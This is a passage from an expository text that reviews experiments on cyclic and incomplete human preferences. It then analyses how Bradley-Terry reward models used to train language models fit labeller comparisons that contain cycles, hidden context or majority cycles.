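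Eighteen Harvard undergraduates answered these five questions three times each in a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who chose e over a and who chose the gamble with the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs. They returned once a week for five weeks and compared all ten pairs 20 times each. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that the students would not remember their earlier answers.

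Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky's statistical test rejected the condition for five of them. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another said he chose the larger prize when two gambles were similar and the better chance of winning when they were very different. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

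Tversky could select his subjects because he only wanted to know whether anyone had reliable cycles, but that selection greatly affects any estimate of how common cycles are. He also ran a single session with 36 new, unscreened students. With the same gambles, 13 of them showed the expected pattern. The number fell to 6 when he doubled the gaps between the chances, and to 8 when he reduced the gaps between the prizes.

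### Rankings that change between choices

Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity too readily. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) corrected the statistics and found that only one subject's violation remained significant. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, cite this correction, which most later authors had overlooked. They also make the more basic objection that even a real violation of this kind does not show that anyone has a cyclic preference.

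In one example, an academic adviser teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. A student offers her two meeting places at a time, and she picks the one closer to that day's classroom. On Mondays she ranks the alumni centre first, the library second and the coffee shop third. On Wednesdays her order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over the term, her choices form the same two-to-one majority cycle as the votes of Condorcet's three voters, although she has an ordinary ranking on each day.

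Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a mixture model. It assumes that each choice follows some strict ranking, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, so P(x, y) is the total probability of the rankings that place x above y. No ranking can place x above y, y above z, and z above x. At most two of these can hold at once, which gives the triangle inequality:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) + P(z, x) ≤ 2.

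The adviser's total is exactly 2. Suppose a second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but their probabilities add up to 2.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce them. For five gambles there are 20 such inequalities, and a mixture of rankings fits the choice probabilities exactly when all 20 hold.

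The student with the 15% figure violated six of the inequalities, but only slightly. The largest total was 2.15, which a mixture of rankings could easily have produced by chance in 20 repetitions (p = 0.34). Only one of Tversky's eight selected students departed significantly from the mixture model.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without screening anyone. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of gambles. One set used Tversky's prizes updated to 2007 dollars, one used gambles with equal expected values, and one offered prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Of the 54 data sets, two violated the mixture model significantly, both from the same student. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce up to about three such violations.

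In simulations, their test detected 77% of violations. But they drew these violations evenly from all the choice probabilities that break the model, many of which break it badly, so the test would miss mild cycles more often. The results show that changing rankings can explain nearly all of these choices, but they don't establish that the participants' rankings actually changed.

They also criticise experiments that force people to choose. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles, or has no preference, may pick each about half the time, so luck determines which one they pick more often. A person who tosses a coin for each pairwise choice among three gambles produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Missing preferences can therefore look like cyclic ones when an experiment requires a choice.

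### The true-and-error model

Michael Birnbaum doubts that people draw a new ranking for every question. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), he assumes instead that a person keeps the same true preferences throughout a block of questions and makes random errors in reporting them.

Three gambles allow eight possible patterns of true preference: six rankings and two cycles. In the true-and-error model, each question has its own error rate, and everyone answers every question at least twice. If the error rate for a question is e, a person gives two different answers to it with probability 2e(1 − e), so researchers can estimate the error rate from how often people switch. They then use the model to estimate the share of people with each true pattern.

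Repeated cycles are much stronger evidence of cyclic preferences than single ones. Suppose a person answers each question wrongly 10% of the time, and their true ranking differs from a cycle in one answer. The probability that they produce that cycle by mistake is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%. To produce it twice, they have to make the same mistake both times and no others, which has a probability of about 0.7%.

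Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, argues that tests based only on choice frequencies can find cyclic preferences where there are none and miss them where they exist. The table shows his two examples in the first and last rows, along with the second adviser's choices.

| How often people choose A over B, B over C, C over A | A possible source | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequalities |
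|---|---|---|---|
| 67%, 67%, 67% | Three different rankings, equally common | Violated | Satisfied |
| 90%, 90%, 30% | One ranking, with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30% | Satisfied | Violated |
| 67%, 67%, 33% | One third of people have a cycle, one third have the reverse cycle, and one third have a ranking | Satisfied | Satisfied |

In the last row, two-thirds of people have cyclic preferences, but neither test detects them because the opposite cycles cancel out. In the second row, nobody has cyclic preferences, yet the triangle inequalities fail because the mixture model allows no errors.

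The true-and-error model also cannot distinguish a cyclic preference from changing rankings if the rankings change too quickly. If someone in the first row draws a new ranking for every question, each of their answers agrees with the cycle two thirds of the time, independently of the others. A person with a true cyclic preference and an error rate of one third would answer with the same probabilities, so repeating the questions could not separate the two. Birnbaum cites evidence that people's repeated answers are not independent, which counts against a new draw for every question.

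Earlier studies with this model found few cycles. In one of them, *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt looked for the cycles that regret theory and majority rule predict. They found that very few people repeated a cyclic pattern, and concluded that transitivity could still be the best description of the data.

### Gambles designed to produce cycles

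Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, suspected that earlier experimenters had used the wrong gambles. They started from a mathematical paradox about independent random quantities. One of their sets contains three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes in pounds:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10 whatever happens.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

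One hundred students at the University of Warwick compared the gambles in 11 sets of this kind, answering every question twice. One set was a control with ordinary bets from research on preference reversals. In the other ten, cycles made up 26.5% of the answer patterns on average. The rate was about 60% in the set above and 6% in the control.

Random error does not explain these cycles well. The 51 most consistent students averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, while the 49 less consistent students averaged 4.6. Across the ten sets, students gave the same three answers on both occasions 366 times, and 117 of these repeated patterns were cycles.

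The students also ranked all three gambles in each set, and these rankings are hard to reconcile with any fixed mixture of rankings. In the set above, Y beat Z in only 35.5% of the pairwise choices but came first in 48.5% of the three-way rankings. Y must rank above Z to come first, so under a fixed mixture it could not come first more often than it beat Z. Students chose Z over Y 129 times when comparing only those two, but in 97 of those cases they ranked Y above Z when X was included, so preferences between two options can depend on what else is available.

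Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction from the one that inspired the design. Students tended to prefer Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z, as regret theory predicts. In the set above, 26 students gave this cycle on both occasions, and nobody repeated the opposite one. Butler and Pogrebna had expected two opposing tendencies because they had adjusted the prizes to resemble preference-reversal bets.

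When Birnbaum fitted the true-and-error model to these data, he found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three of the 11 sets, where he estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of the students had a true cyclic preference. For the set above, the 95% confidence interval starts at 40%. Across all 11 sets, the average for the more common cycle was 18%, higher than in earlier studies.

These are the strongest results for cycles among the experiments discussed here, and they come from a critic of earlier claims. But the model fits badly for the set with the most cycles, where a measure of misfit that should be near 53 was 156. The model also assumes that preferences stay the same, but the students ranked the gambles between the two rounds of pairwise choices, which may have changed their preferences.

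The percentages also depend heavily on the choice of gambles. A pilot study had already singled out the set above, on which 19 of 27 people cycled. When Butler and Pogrebna swapped the lowest prizes of X and Z and raised Z's top prize to 30 to compensate, the number of cycles fell from 119 out of 200 to 42. The 18% is an average over gambles designed to produce cycles, so it is weak evidence of how often cycles occur among ordinary options.

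### Using response times to rule out noise

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) infer preferences from both what people choose and how long they take. People answer easy questions faster and with fewer mistakes than hard ones, so a choice that goes against someone's preference tends to be slow. The authors infer a preference for x over y only if x was chosen at least as often as y within every time limit, whether one second, two seconds or any other.

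They assume that a person's strength of preference for x over y varies randomly around a fixed average. Its sign determines the choice on each occasion and its size determines the speed, with stronger preferences producing faster choices. Suppose the person chooses x more often than y within every time limit. Then preferences for x exceed any given strength more often than preferences for y do, so the average must favour x.

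If every preference in a cycle passes the test, changing rankings cannot explain the data either. If the person draws a new ordinary utility function each time, then every average strength of preference is a difference between two average utilities, and such differences cannot all be positive around a loop.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people lay in a brain scanner and made 200 choices each between gambles much like Tversky's. The test could establish every preference in about 21% of the possible loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of those loops, 19% in the first experiment and 14% in the second were cycles. Of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity, 19% in the first experiment and 40% in the second were genuine cycles by this standard. The remaining violations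 could be noise or cycles.

In one such cycle, a participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of trials. But they chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials. They preferred the better chance when two gambles were close together and the larger prize when they were further apart, which is the reverse of what Tversky's students did. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that the most common cycles had this general form, in which a choice involving a large trade-off contradicts a series of choices involving small ones.

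The authors present this as conclusive evidence of cyclic preferences. Their conclusion holds for a wide range of error models, but it assumes that faster choices reflect stronger preferences. People who always look at the prize before the chance of winning it, for instance, might choose large prizes quickly without strongly preferring them. The response-time curves for the less common choices also rest on very few observations, since this participant made those choices only about seven, two and eight times in 20 trials per pair.

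Support for cycles has also come from sceptics. In *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice*, Pessach, Tsetsos, Regenwetter and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication, and found violations of transitivity using the statistical method Regenwetter had recommended in 2011. People's choices were transitive much more often when the display made it easy to combine all the features of one option before looking at the other. This fits the explanation given by Tversky's student, whose cycle came from comparing the gambles one feature at a time.

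### Are preference reversals cycles?

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the preference reversal in 1971. They showed 173 students six pairs of bets, each pairing a likely small prize with an unlikely large one. The students chose one bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 priced the large-prize bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the small-prize bet.

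The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding in 1979. They suspected, among other things, that the students had no reason to answer carefully, so they paid some of their own subjects according to their decisions. In one pair of bets, the safer bet gave a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while the long shot gave an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. When real money was at stake, people who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher about 70% of the time, compared with 56% when it was not. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and pricing the safer bet higher, occurred only about 13% of the time with real money.

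In *Preference Reversal*, Braga (2003) describes two interpretations of the phenomenon. People may have intransitive preferences, or they may violate procedure invariance, the assumption that different ways of measuring a preference give the same result. On the second interpretation, people may choose consistently and price consistently but weigh prizes more heavily when they set a price than when they choose.

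In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished cyclic preferences from mispricing by adding a cash option to each pair of bets. Suppose a person chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $3. They then choose between each bet and $4 in cash. If they choose the long shot over $4, and $4 over the safer bet, their choices form a cycle. If they choose $4 over the long shot, they overpriced the long shot. If they choose the safer bet over $4, they underpriced the safer bet.

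Only 10% of the reversals that the researchers could classify in this way were cycles. People had overpriced just the long shot in about 66% of cases, underpriced just the safer bet in 6%, and done both in 18%. The usual way of paying people based on the prices they state may give them a reason to misstate those prices if their preferences violate independence. The researchers avoided this problem by using the prices only to decide which of the two bets a person would play.

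This classification relies on single choices, so error could add to any category. It also has no category for the acyclic preferences that Hara and colleagues used to explain reversals. Someone indifferent between the cash and the long shot must still choose one, and that arbitrary choice determines whether they are classified as having a cycle or as having overpriced the long shot.

Other evidence also suggests that mispricing matters more than cycles. In 1991, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported cycles in an experiment that didn't ask for any prices. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiment in 1993 and found that transitive preferences with errors could explain the choices, although some of their estimated error rates were above 25%. The control gambles in the Warwick experiment were typical preference-reversal bets (a 2/3 chance of £12, a 1/3 chance of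 £28 and a certain £7), and only one student in 100 gave the same cycle twice.

### Letting people not choose

Experiments on cyclic preferences nearly always require subjects to choose one of the options, so they cannot detect a missing preference. To detect one, an experimenter has to offer another response and then show that the subjects who use it are not indifferent.

Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people postpone a choice between lotteries at a small cost. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, because either lottery would suit them now, but an undecided person might pay for more time. Enough people did so for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude, in 2006, that preferences were significantly incomplete. However, a person with a clear preference today could also postpone because they expect their tastes to change.

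Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) used a version of the small-improvement test. Their subjects compared a bet with unknown odds to a series of bets with known odds, which improved from one question to the next. On each question, they could choose either bet or leave the decision to chance. Many subjects left it to chance repeatedly. Someone who prefers better odds can be exactly indifferent on at most one question in the series, so indifference cannot explain all of these choices. The known odds were explicit, so subjects could see each improvement, unlike the coffee drinker who cannot taste a small one.

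People with complete preferences could still behave this way, because those who follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule may randomise to hedge against the unknown odds. Cettolin and Riedl therefore describe the behaviour as evidence of either incomplete preferences or a preference for randomising.

Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) showed that people also randomise when they know the odds. They asked subjects the same question three times in a row and told them so beforehand. A large majority still gave different answers, mainly on questions where neither option was clearly better. Forgetting cannot explain this, and a change of mind within a few seconds seems unlikely. Some subjects were also willing to pay to have a coin toss decide, which an indifferent person would not do.

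A complete preference can rank a mixture of two options above either option alone, so deliberate randomisation does not prove that a preference is missing. It does complicate the research on cycles, because the subjects were switching on purpose, while their switches would count as mistakes under the true-and-error model and as changes of ranking under the mixture model.

Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti studied missing preferences more directly in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* by asking subjects to rank gambles and letting them leave some unranked. The experimenters estimated each subject's preferences from the ranking and used the estimate to choose the gamble that determined the payment, so subjects could leave gambles unranked and still be paid. About 40% of subjects left some gambles unranked, though most of them did so rarely.

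Nielsen and Rigotti also looked for indirect signs of incompleteness in people's other answers, and found them in up to 98% of subjects. The gap between 40% and 98% shows how much the result depends on the definition. People may not recognise or want to admit that they are undecided, while an indirect measure may count ordinary errors as indecision. Incompleteness was about as common when the odds were known as when they were not, which suggests that people were more unsure of their tastes than of their beliefs. This favours modelling incompleteness with sets of utilities over Bewley's sets of beliefs.

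Nielsen and Rigotti saw more inconsistencies and reversals when they forced people to choose. Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) similarly found, using real goods, that people who could pay a small cost to defer a choice were more consistent when they did choose than people who had to choose every time. Some apparent cycles in forced-choice data may therefore come from questions that people would have preferred to leave unanswered.

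### From gambles to long texts

None of these experiments measured how often people have cyclic or missing preferences between long written answers, which labellers compare when developers train a reward model. The laboratory percentages don't apply to those comparisons, because most of the gambles differ only in the prize and the chance of winning it, and experimenters adjusted both until cycles were likely. Two answers to a medical question may differ in accuracy, tone, length and what they leave out. Comparing them one feature at a time could produce cycles, as it did for Tversky's student, but nobody can space texts along these features as evenly as Tversky spaced his gambles.

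The methods for separating error from preference are also hard to apply to labellers' judgments. Asking the same question 20 times works if people forget their earlier answers, as they plausibly do when the question is about a spinner with a 9/24 chance of winning $4.50. A labeller who has read two essays will probably remember them, and may repeat the first verdict out of habit. If each pair goes to a different labeller, any cycle may be just a majority cycle. Response times help little when labellers spend most of the time reading.

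Tests for missing preferences face other obstacles. In the gambling experiments, people received the outcome of a choice they had made, so paying to postpone a decision could indicate that they lacked a preference. Labellers usually have no stake in which answer wins, and may skip a comparison because it is tedious. The small-improvement test needs a change that everyone regards as better and that affects nothing else. Raising a prize by a dollar does this, but adding a helpful sentence to an essay also makes it longer, and some readers will like the essay less as a result.

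## What a single reward learns from comparisons it cannot fit

### Choice frequencies in place of gambles

Training a language model to maximise its average reward treats the reward as a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. Such a utility can exist for text. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a developer who has preferences over whole language models, each of which assigns every prompt a lottery over responses. They show that the developer's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if some function r ranks the models by

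Σ π(y | x)·r(x, y), summed over all prompts x and responses y,

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y. The function is unique up to a constant for each prompt and one positive factor shared by all prompts. Doubling the rewards on a single prompt therefore changes the preferences, because an improvement there would count twice as much against improvements elsewhere.

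This r represents which trade-offs the developer would accept. It agrees with a fitted Bradley-Terry reward only if the log-odds of a choice are proportional to the utility gap, with the same constant for every pair of responses and every prompt. An obvious spelling mistake can break this condition, because nearly all labellers pick the corrected version, which makes the log-odds large even though the utility gap is small.

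The mismatch matters as soon as a policy mixes responses. Suppose a medical question has an excellent answer, a cautious one and a harmful one. Labellers choose the excellent answer over the cautious one 73% of the time, and the cautious answer over the harmful one 95% of the time. If the cautious answer has reward 0, the excellent one gets about 1 and the harmful one about −2.9. A policy that gives the excellent answer three times in four and the harmful answer otherwise has an average reward of about 0, the same as a policy that always gives the cautious answer. Nobody asked the labellers whether a one-in-four chance of harm was acceptable, although an interviewer measuring utility with gambles, as in the example of the trip to Bangkok, would have asked them this.

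The scale also determines how far training moves a policy. With the usual penalty for diverging from the first-stage model, and a penalty weight of 1, a nine-to-one vote for one answer over another multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by nine. Improving a policy on some prompts can also make it worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation comparisons through a run of direct preference optimization and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start.

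They also prove that yes-or-no verdicts cannot settle such trade-offs. Two models might differ on two prompts, with each model better on one. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would then supply identical comparison data but want different models, so no algorithm that uses only this data can satisfy both. Choice frequencies add information, but they solve the problem only if they track importance in the way just described.

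As an alternative to plain comparisons, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The payments were hypothetical. In one experiment, labellers also chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the labeller liked the model chosen using the amounts at least as much as the other model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for the model chosen using comparisons.

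This is fairly direct evidence that comparisons lose something labellers care about. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the stated amounts don't follow the logistic distribution in the Bradley-Terry model, but this argument is weaker because the model assumes that distribution for the noise in repeated judgements of one pair, not for how values vary across pairs. Willingness to pay also doesn't measure attitudes to risk, and using it requires utility to be linear in money. They leave eliciting utilities from choices between lotteries to future work.

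### When one reward fits exactly

The difficulties so far arise even if a reward reproduces every choice frequency, but often no reward can. For a given prompt, let ℓ(A, B) be the log-odds that a labeller chooses A over B, so that ℓ(B, A) = −ℓ(A, B). The Bradley-Terry model requires a reward r such that ℓ(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) for every pair that labellers compare. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that, if the comparisons connect all the responses, such a reward exists if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop. This total is called the cycle sum.

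One direction takes a line. If a reward exists, the sum around A, B and C is

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0,

and longer loops cancel in the same way.

For the other direction, suppose every cycle sum is zero. Give any one response Z reward 0, and define the reward of every other response as the sum of the log-odds along a chain of compared pairs from it to Z. Every chain from a given response to Z gives the same sum, because going out along one chain and back along another makes a closed loop, whose sum is zero. For any compared pair A and B, one chain from A to Z steps to B and then follows B's chain, so r(A) = ℓ(A, B) + r(B), as the model requires. Fishburn's function φ reduces to ordinary expected utility by the same argument when its totals around every loop are zero.

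If labellers compare every pair, it is enough to check loops of three, since longer loops can be cut into triangles. The condition is still demanding, even for ten responses. They have 45 pairwise log-odds, but their rewards give only nine independent differences, so the data must satisfy 36 independent equations for the rewards to fit exactly.

The simplest failure comes from Condorcet's three voters, where each of three responses beats the next in a cycle with probability 2/3. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same numbers. The log-odds of each win are log 2, so the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

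Raising a response's reward lowers the average loss if that response wins more often in the data than the model predicts, and increases the loss if it wins less often. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins must therefore equal its observed wins. In the cycle, every response wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one rival and 1/3 of those with the other, and these rates add up to 1. Equal rewards predict ½ + ½, which is also 1. Because the loss is strictly convex in the reward differences, only equal rewards give the best fit.

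The fitted reward thus predicts an even split for each pair. Its loss is 1 bit per comparison, about 0.08 bits more than the 0.918 bits of a model that predicts the true probabilities. All three responses receive the same reward, so training a policy on it favours none of them, just as if the labellers had tossed coins.

### The fit as a projection

With unequal votes, a reward may fit only part of the pattern. Xing shows that when votes are fairly close to even, Bradley-Terry fitting approximates a least-squares projection. The projection splits the log-odds into reward differences, which it keeps, and a part that circulates around loops, which it discards. This split is a combinatorial Hodge decomposition.

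For three responses compared equally often, the projection subtracts a third of the cycle sum from each log-odds in the loop. In Condorcet's cycle, each log-odds is log 2 and a third of the cycle sum is also log 2, so every log-odds becomes zero. Xing also finds that the loss from the discarded part is about one eighth of that part's average square. For Condorcet's cycle, this formula gives 0.087 bits, close to the exact 0.082.

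The projection can reverse a ranking even where no majority cycle exists. In Xing's example, the log-odds are e for A over B, e for A over C and 5e for B over C, where e is a small positive number. A majority prefers A to both rivals, and a majority prefers B to C. The cycle sum is e + 5e − e = 5e, so the fit subtracts 5e/3 from each step around the loop:

- A over B: e − 5e/3 = −2e/3
- B over C: 5e − 5e/3 = 10e/3
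- C over A: −e − 5e/3 = −8e/3

With C at 0, A gets a reward of 8e/3 and B gets 10e/3. The fit ranks B first, although most labellers prefer A to B. The result doesn't depend on the votes being nearly even. Solving the exact equations for e = 0.4 gives these figures:

| Pair | Labellers' choices | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

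B ranks first because it beats C overwhelmingly. Fitting that win requires a large gap between B and C, while the modest vote for A over C favours a small gap between A and C, so A falls below B. Without C in the data, A would rank first. The ranking also depends on how often each pair appears. If the data contained three comparisons of A with B for every two of each other pair, the fit would put A first, even if no labeller's opinion changed.

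In Xing's example, labellers have limited attention. A is the best response and C the worst, but people compare B with C more carefully than the other pairs, so only a modest majority prefers A to C even though those two differ most. The arithmetic would be the same if something other than limited attention produced these majorities. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, Xing found a circulating part too large to be sampling noise.

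#### Majority cycles and unequal strengths

Both examples have nonzero cycle sums, but the reward model fails on them in different ways. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that a response preferred by a majority get the higher reward, which is a weaker condition than an exact fit. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no majority cycle. Condorcet's three voters produce a majority cycle, so no reward can meet even this weaker condition for them.

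In Xing's example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C agree with all three majorities, but the fitting procedure chooses rewards that contradict one of them. Replacing the logistic curve with another would not make the fit exact. In any model where a larger reward gap means more wins, giving A a higher reward than B implies that A beats C more often than B does. In the example, A beats C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time.

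A nonzero cycle sum is therefore poor evidence that anyone has cyclic preferences. Birnbaum gives the example of a person who always ranks A over B over C, but errs 10% of the time when choosing between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. From the first two rates, Bradley-Terry predicts that the person will choose A over C almost 99% of the time, but the person does so only 70% of the time. The cycle sum is about 3.5, which is larger than for Condorcet's three voters.

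### Pooling people with different preferences

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule, if every pair of responses is equally likely to appear in the data, the data are unlimited and the reward function is unrestricted. They define a response's Borda count as its average chance of winning against the alternatives. In the table above, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B wins 64% and C wins 26%, so the Borda order is B, A, C, the same order the fit produced.

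This is because each response's predicted total of wins matches its observed total. If the fit gives A a higher reward than B, it predicts that A does better than B against every other response and wins more than half of its comparisons with B. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, so A must also have won more often in the data.

The theorem covers more than disagreement between labellers. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". This can be the labeller's identity, the instructions they followed or the day of the week. Regenwetter's academic adviser, whose ranking of meeting places depends on where she teaches that day, would produce data with hidden context even if she were the only labeller.

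Borda counts don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system advises high-school students on applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from an answer that mentions the grants and 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 1.2 units. But the answer that omits them wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward for mentioning them is about 1.4 points lower than the reward for omitting them.

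Here the reward at least agrees with the majority. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even when every majority vote agrees with average utility, the fit can rank two responses against both. People with ordinary rankings could produce the votes in the table, since the probabilities around the loop add up to 188%, below the 200% limit for mixtures of rankings. If A also had the highest average utility, the fit would contradict both the majority and average utility.

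The fitted reward ranks responses by average utility if hidden differences shift each response's utility by amounts drawn independently from the same distribution, apart from some unusual distributions. Ordinary carelessness might come close to meeting this condition, but systematic disagreement between groups does not, because some responses divide people more than others. For example, a response about Pell Grants divides people more than one about essay deadlines.

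The paper also shows that the reward measures a response's Borda count, which equals its average percentile, the share of alternatives each person ranks below it, averaged across people. If someone ranks a response last, it gets the same percentile from them whether it would ruin their prospects or is merely their least favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that ignoring intensity is sometimes welcome, since a rule that followed the most intense preferences could let a few extreme labellers control the outcome.

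*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (a 2026 survey) lists the known defects that reward models inherit from the Borda rule. A majority can prefer another option to the Borda winner, as it prefers A to B here. Labellers can also gain by lying. If enough of A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's share against C would fall below 80%, its average would fall below 60%, and A would win. The averages also depend on which other responses are in the pool. Adding a second response just like C would raise B's average from 64% to 72% and leave A's at 60%. The maximal-lottery rule would give A probability 1 in all these cases, because a majority prefers A to each rival.

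Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effects of pooling in a real dataset. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, labellers compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a standard reward model is trained without information about which criterion they used. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful content. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of the prompts, compared with 52% for one trained only on helpfulness and 25% for one trained on both. When they trained a model to predict a spread of scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end of that spread, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%.

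Real training departs from the ideal fit described by the Borda theorem because developers don't sample pairs uniformly and a neural network's rewards for different responses can't be set freely. When sampling is uneven, the fit still matches each response's total wins, but a response that mostly faced weak rivals could win more easily, and the reward corrects for this only as well as the Bradley-Terry model allows.

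### How likely is a majority cycle?

Liu and colleagues estimate how often a group of people with ordinary rankings would produce a majority cycle. They first drew at random the shares of a population that hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. They then proved a theorem for larger sets. If each of m labellers independently picks a ranking of n responses at random, with all rankings equally likely and m at least 3, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

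1 − c₁·e^(−c₂·n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, for any number of labellers from three up.

Dong and colleagues cite this result as showing that cycles become certain "as the annotator pool grows", but it does not show that, and the claim is false. With three responses and uniformly random rankings, the probability of a cycle is 5.6% for three labellers (12 of the 216 possible combinations) and approaches only about 8.8% as the number of labellers grows.

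Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. Suppose three labellers rank the responses at random, and the responses are divided into separate groups of three. Each group has a 1-in-18 chance of containing a cycle, independently of the others. The chance of at least one cycle is then at least about 44% with 30 responses and above 99% with 300. The true probabilities are higher because cycles can also include responses from different groups.

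The assumption that all rankings are equally likely implies that no majority prefers one response to another. Liu and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each response a positive weight. A labeller's ranking is then drawn one response at a time, and each remaining response is picked with probability proportional to its weight. The theorem still holds if the weights stay within fixed bounds, but its constants now depend on those bounds and on the number of labellers.

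This version is weaker evidence against reward models than it appears. If two responses have weights λ and μ, a labeller drawn from this population ranks the first above the second with probability λ/(λ + μ). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithms of the weights as rewards, so the population's choice probabilities have cycle sums of exactly zero. The cycles in the theorem come from sampling variation in a small panel. If the weights differ and the set of responses is fixed, adding labellers makes the cycles disappear, and a reward fitted to enough labellers would be correct. In contrast, a population split equally between the rankings of Condorcet's three voters has a majority cycle however many people vote.

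A cycle does not always affect which response comes first. In an example from the same paper, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote. The fourth also has the highest Borda count, so a reward fitted to uniformly sampled pairs would rank it first. But under random rankings, such overall winners become rare as the number of responses, n, grows. Liu and colleagues show that with three labellers, the probability of one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

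### Do richer features make the fit worse?

A reward model converts the prompt and response into a vector of features, called an embedding, and computes the reward from that vector, so two responses with the same features must get the same reward. Dong and colleagues ask how the choice of features affects how well a reward fits judgements pooled from many people.

They measure the excess loss, which is the average loss above that of a model that knows every choice probability, and split it into two terms:

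- The embedding loss is the information lost by treating different responses as identical. For each pair of feature vectors, the model can at best learn the average choice probability of all the response pairs that share them.
- The agreement cost is the remaining gap between these averaged probabilities and the ones the reward predicts. It arises when the averages have nonzero cycle sums, or when training has not found the best reward.

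The example again uses the three-response cycle, with two yes-or-no features. The first feature is present in responses 1 and 3 and absent in response 2, so a model given only this feature cannot distinguish responses 1 and 3. Response 1 beats response 2 with probability 2/3, and response 3 beats response 2 with probability 1/3. These average to 1/2, which hides the cycle. A flat reward fits the averages perfectly, and all of the excess loss is embedding loss. A model given both features can distinguish all three responses, so the embedding loss is zero, but a single reward cannot fit the cycle, and all of the excess loss is agreement cost.

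Dong and colleagues prove that as the model gains features, with each set containing the information in the previous one, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They conclude that both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal.

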